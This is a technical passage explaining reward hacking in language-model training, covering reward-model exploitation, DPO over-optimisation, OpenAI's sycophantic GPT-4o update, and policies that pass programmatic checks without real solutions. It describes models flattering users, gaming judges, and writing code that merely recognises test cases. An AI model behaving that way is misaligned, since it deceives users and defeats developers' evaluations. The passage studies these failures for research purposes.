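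But retraining doesn't always help. Baldo and colleagues turned the habits they had found into about 15,000 new pairs, added these to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. The policy exploited that one too, mostly through different habits. The new reward model was 78.6% accurate on test pairs and the old one 78.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the old weaknesses or the new ones. The experiment retrained the reward model only once, with labels that came from the penalty rules, so it is weaker evidence against collecting new human judgements throughout a run.

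### Fixed pairs can be over-optimised too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can follow a similar curve. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

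Gao's formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted them about as well as the formula, so the fit doesn't show that the same mechanism causes both declines. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening the gap indefinitely.

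Length explains part of the decline. Longer summaries tend to win in human comparisons, and models, especially weaker ones, learned to favour length in general. But correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

A policy trained on fixed labels can't get a better label by writing a different answer, so it can't hack a reward in the usual sense. It can still learn a feature that separates accepted answers from rejected ones in the training data and overuse it in answers that the data doesn't cover. The training statistics are little help in detecting this, since among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who trains on fixed labels therefore needs outside tests just as much as one who uses a reward model.

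### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Users of a deployed model can also judge its new answers. Their clicks have two values, like fixed labels, but new clicks keep arriving as the model changes. A user's immediate reaction may differ from a careful judgement.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, among other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting this behaviour, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. In an earlier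 post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update also used fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, among other changes. OpenAI called its assessment early and did not publish a test that separated the effect of the thumbs data from the rest. It noted that each change had looked beneficial by itself. New rewards can together reverse a ranking that neither would reverse alone. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, while two new rewards favour the flattering answer by 0.5 and 0.2. The frank answer still has the higher total if only one new reward is added, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 if both are.

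Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good but did not measure sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal used to train the update. Answers that get undeserved approval in training are likely to get it again in such a test.

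The people who click may not represent all users either. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users want frank criticism of their business plans and 200 want praise. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second give a thumbs-up when they get what they want, frank answers get 8 clicks and praise gets 20. This is less of a problem for Cursor's Tab model, since programmers respond to its suggestions as part of their work. BCO's weighting can correct for differences between the prompts behind each kind of label, but not for differences in who clicks.

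Chatbot Arena provides evidence that the source of the judgements matters. Volunteers on the site ask their own questions and choose between two models' answers. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on the site's 2024 votes, its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.7, but its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data instead raised the safety score to 93.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. The two datasets also contain different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

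### Hacking a two-valued verdict

Because a yes-or-no reward has a maximum, a policy can't gain by exaggerating an answer that already passes, but it can still find an easier way to pass. Reflection trained Beam to follow instructions about length, format and required words, with small programs checking each answer. When these checks were the only reward, the model learned to satisfy them without properly doing what the user had asked. Reflection then gave a reward only if the program accepted the answer and a judge model found that it addressed the request.

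Using fewer reward values isn't always enough to prevent reward hacking. To teach Beam when to say "I don't know", Reflection first used five levels of reward, which depended partly on how confident an answer sounded. The policy learned to exploit the judge's reliance on wording. Reflection then used only three levels, for correct answers, wrong answers and declining to answer. This gave the policy one less thing to exploit, but Reflection also had to tell the judge to penalise responses that listed several possible answers.

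A verdict can also make a hack permanent. Suppose a policy attempting a hard programming task writes a real solution 1% of the time, writes code that merely recognises the test cases 4% of the time, and fails the tests otherwise. Both kinds of program pass the tests, so both earn +1. With exact gradients and a separate logit for each outcome, as in the earlier example of two accepted answers, by the time 90% of attempts pass, 88% of all attempts are hacks and only 2% are real solutions. After that, the reward does nothing to move the policy back towards real solutions.

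A second check that rejects the hack would prevent this, but the policy would then succeed on only 1% of its first attempts, so about 92% of groups of eight would contain no success.
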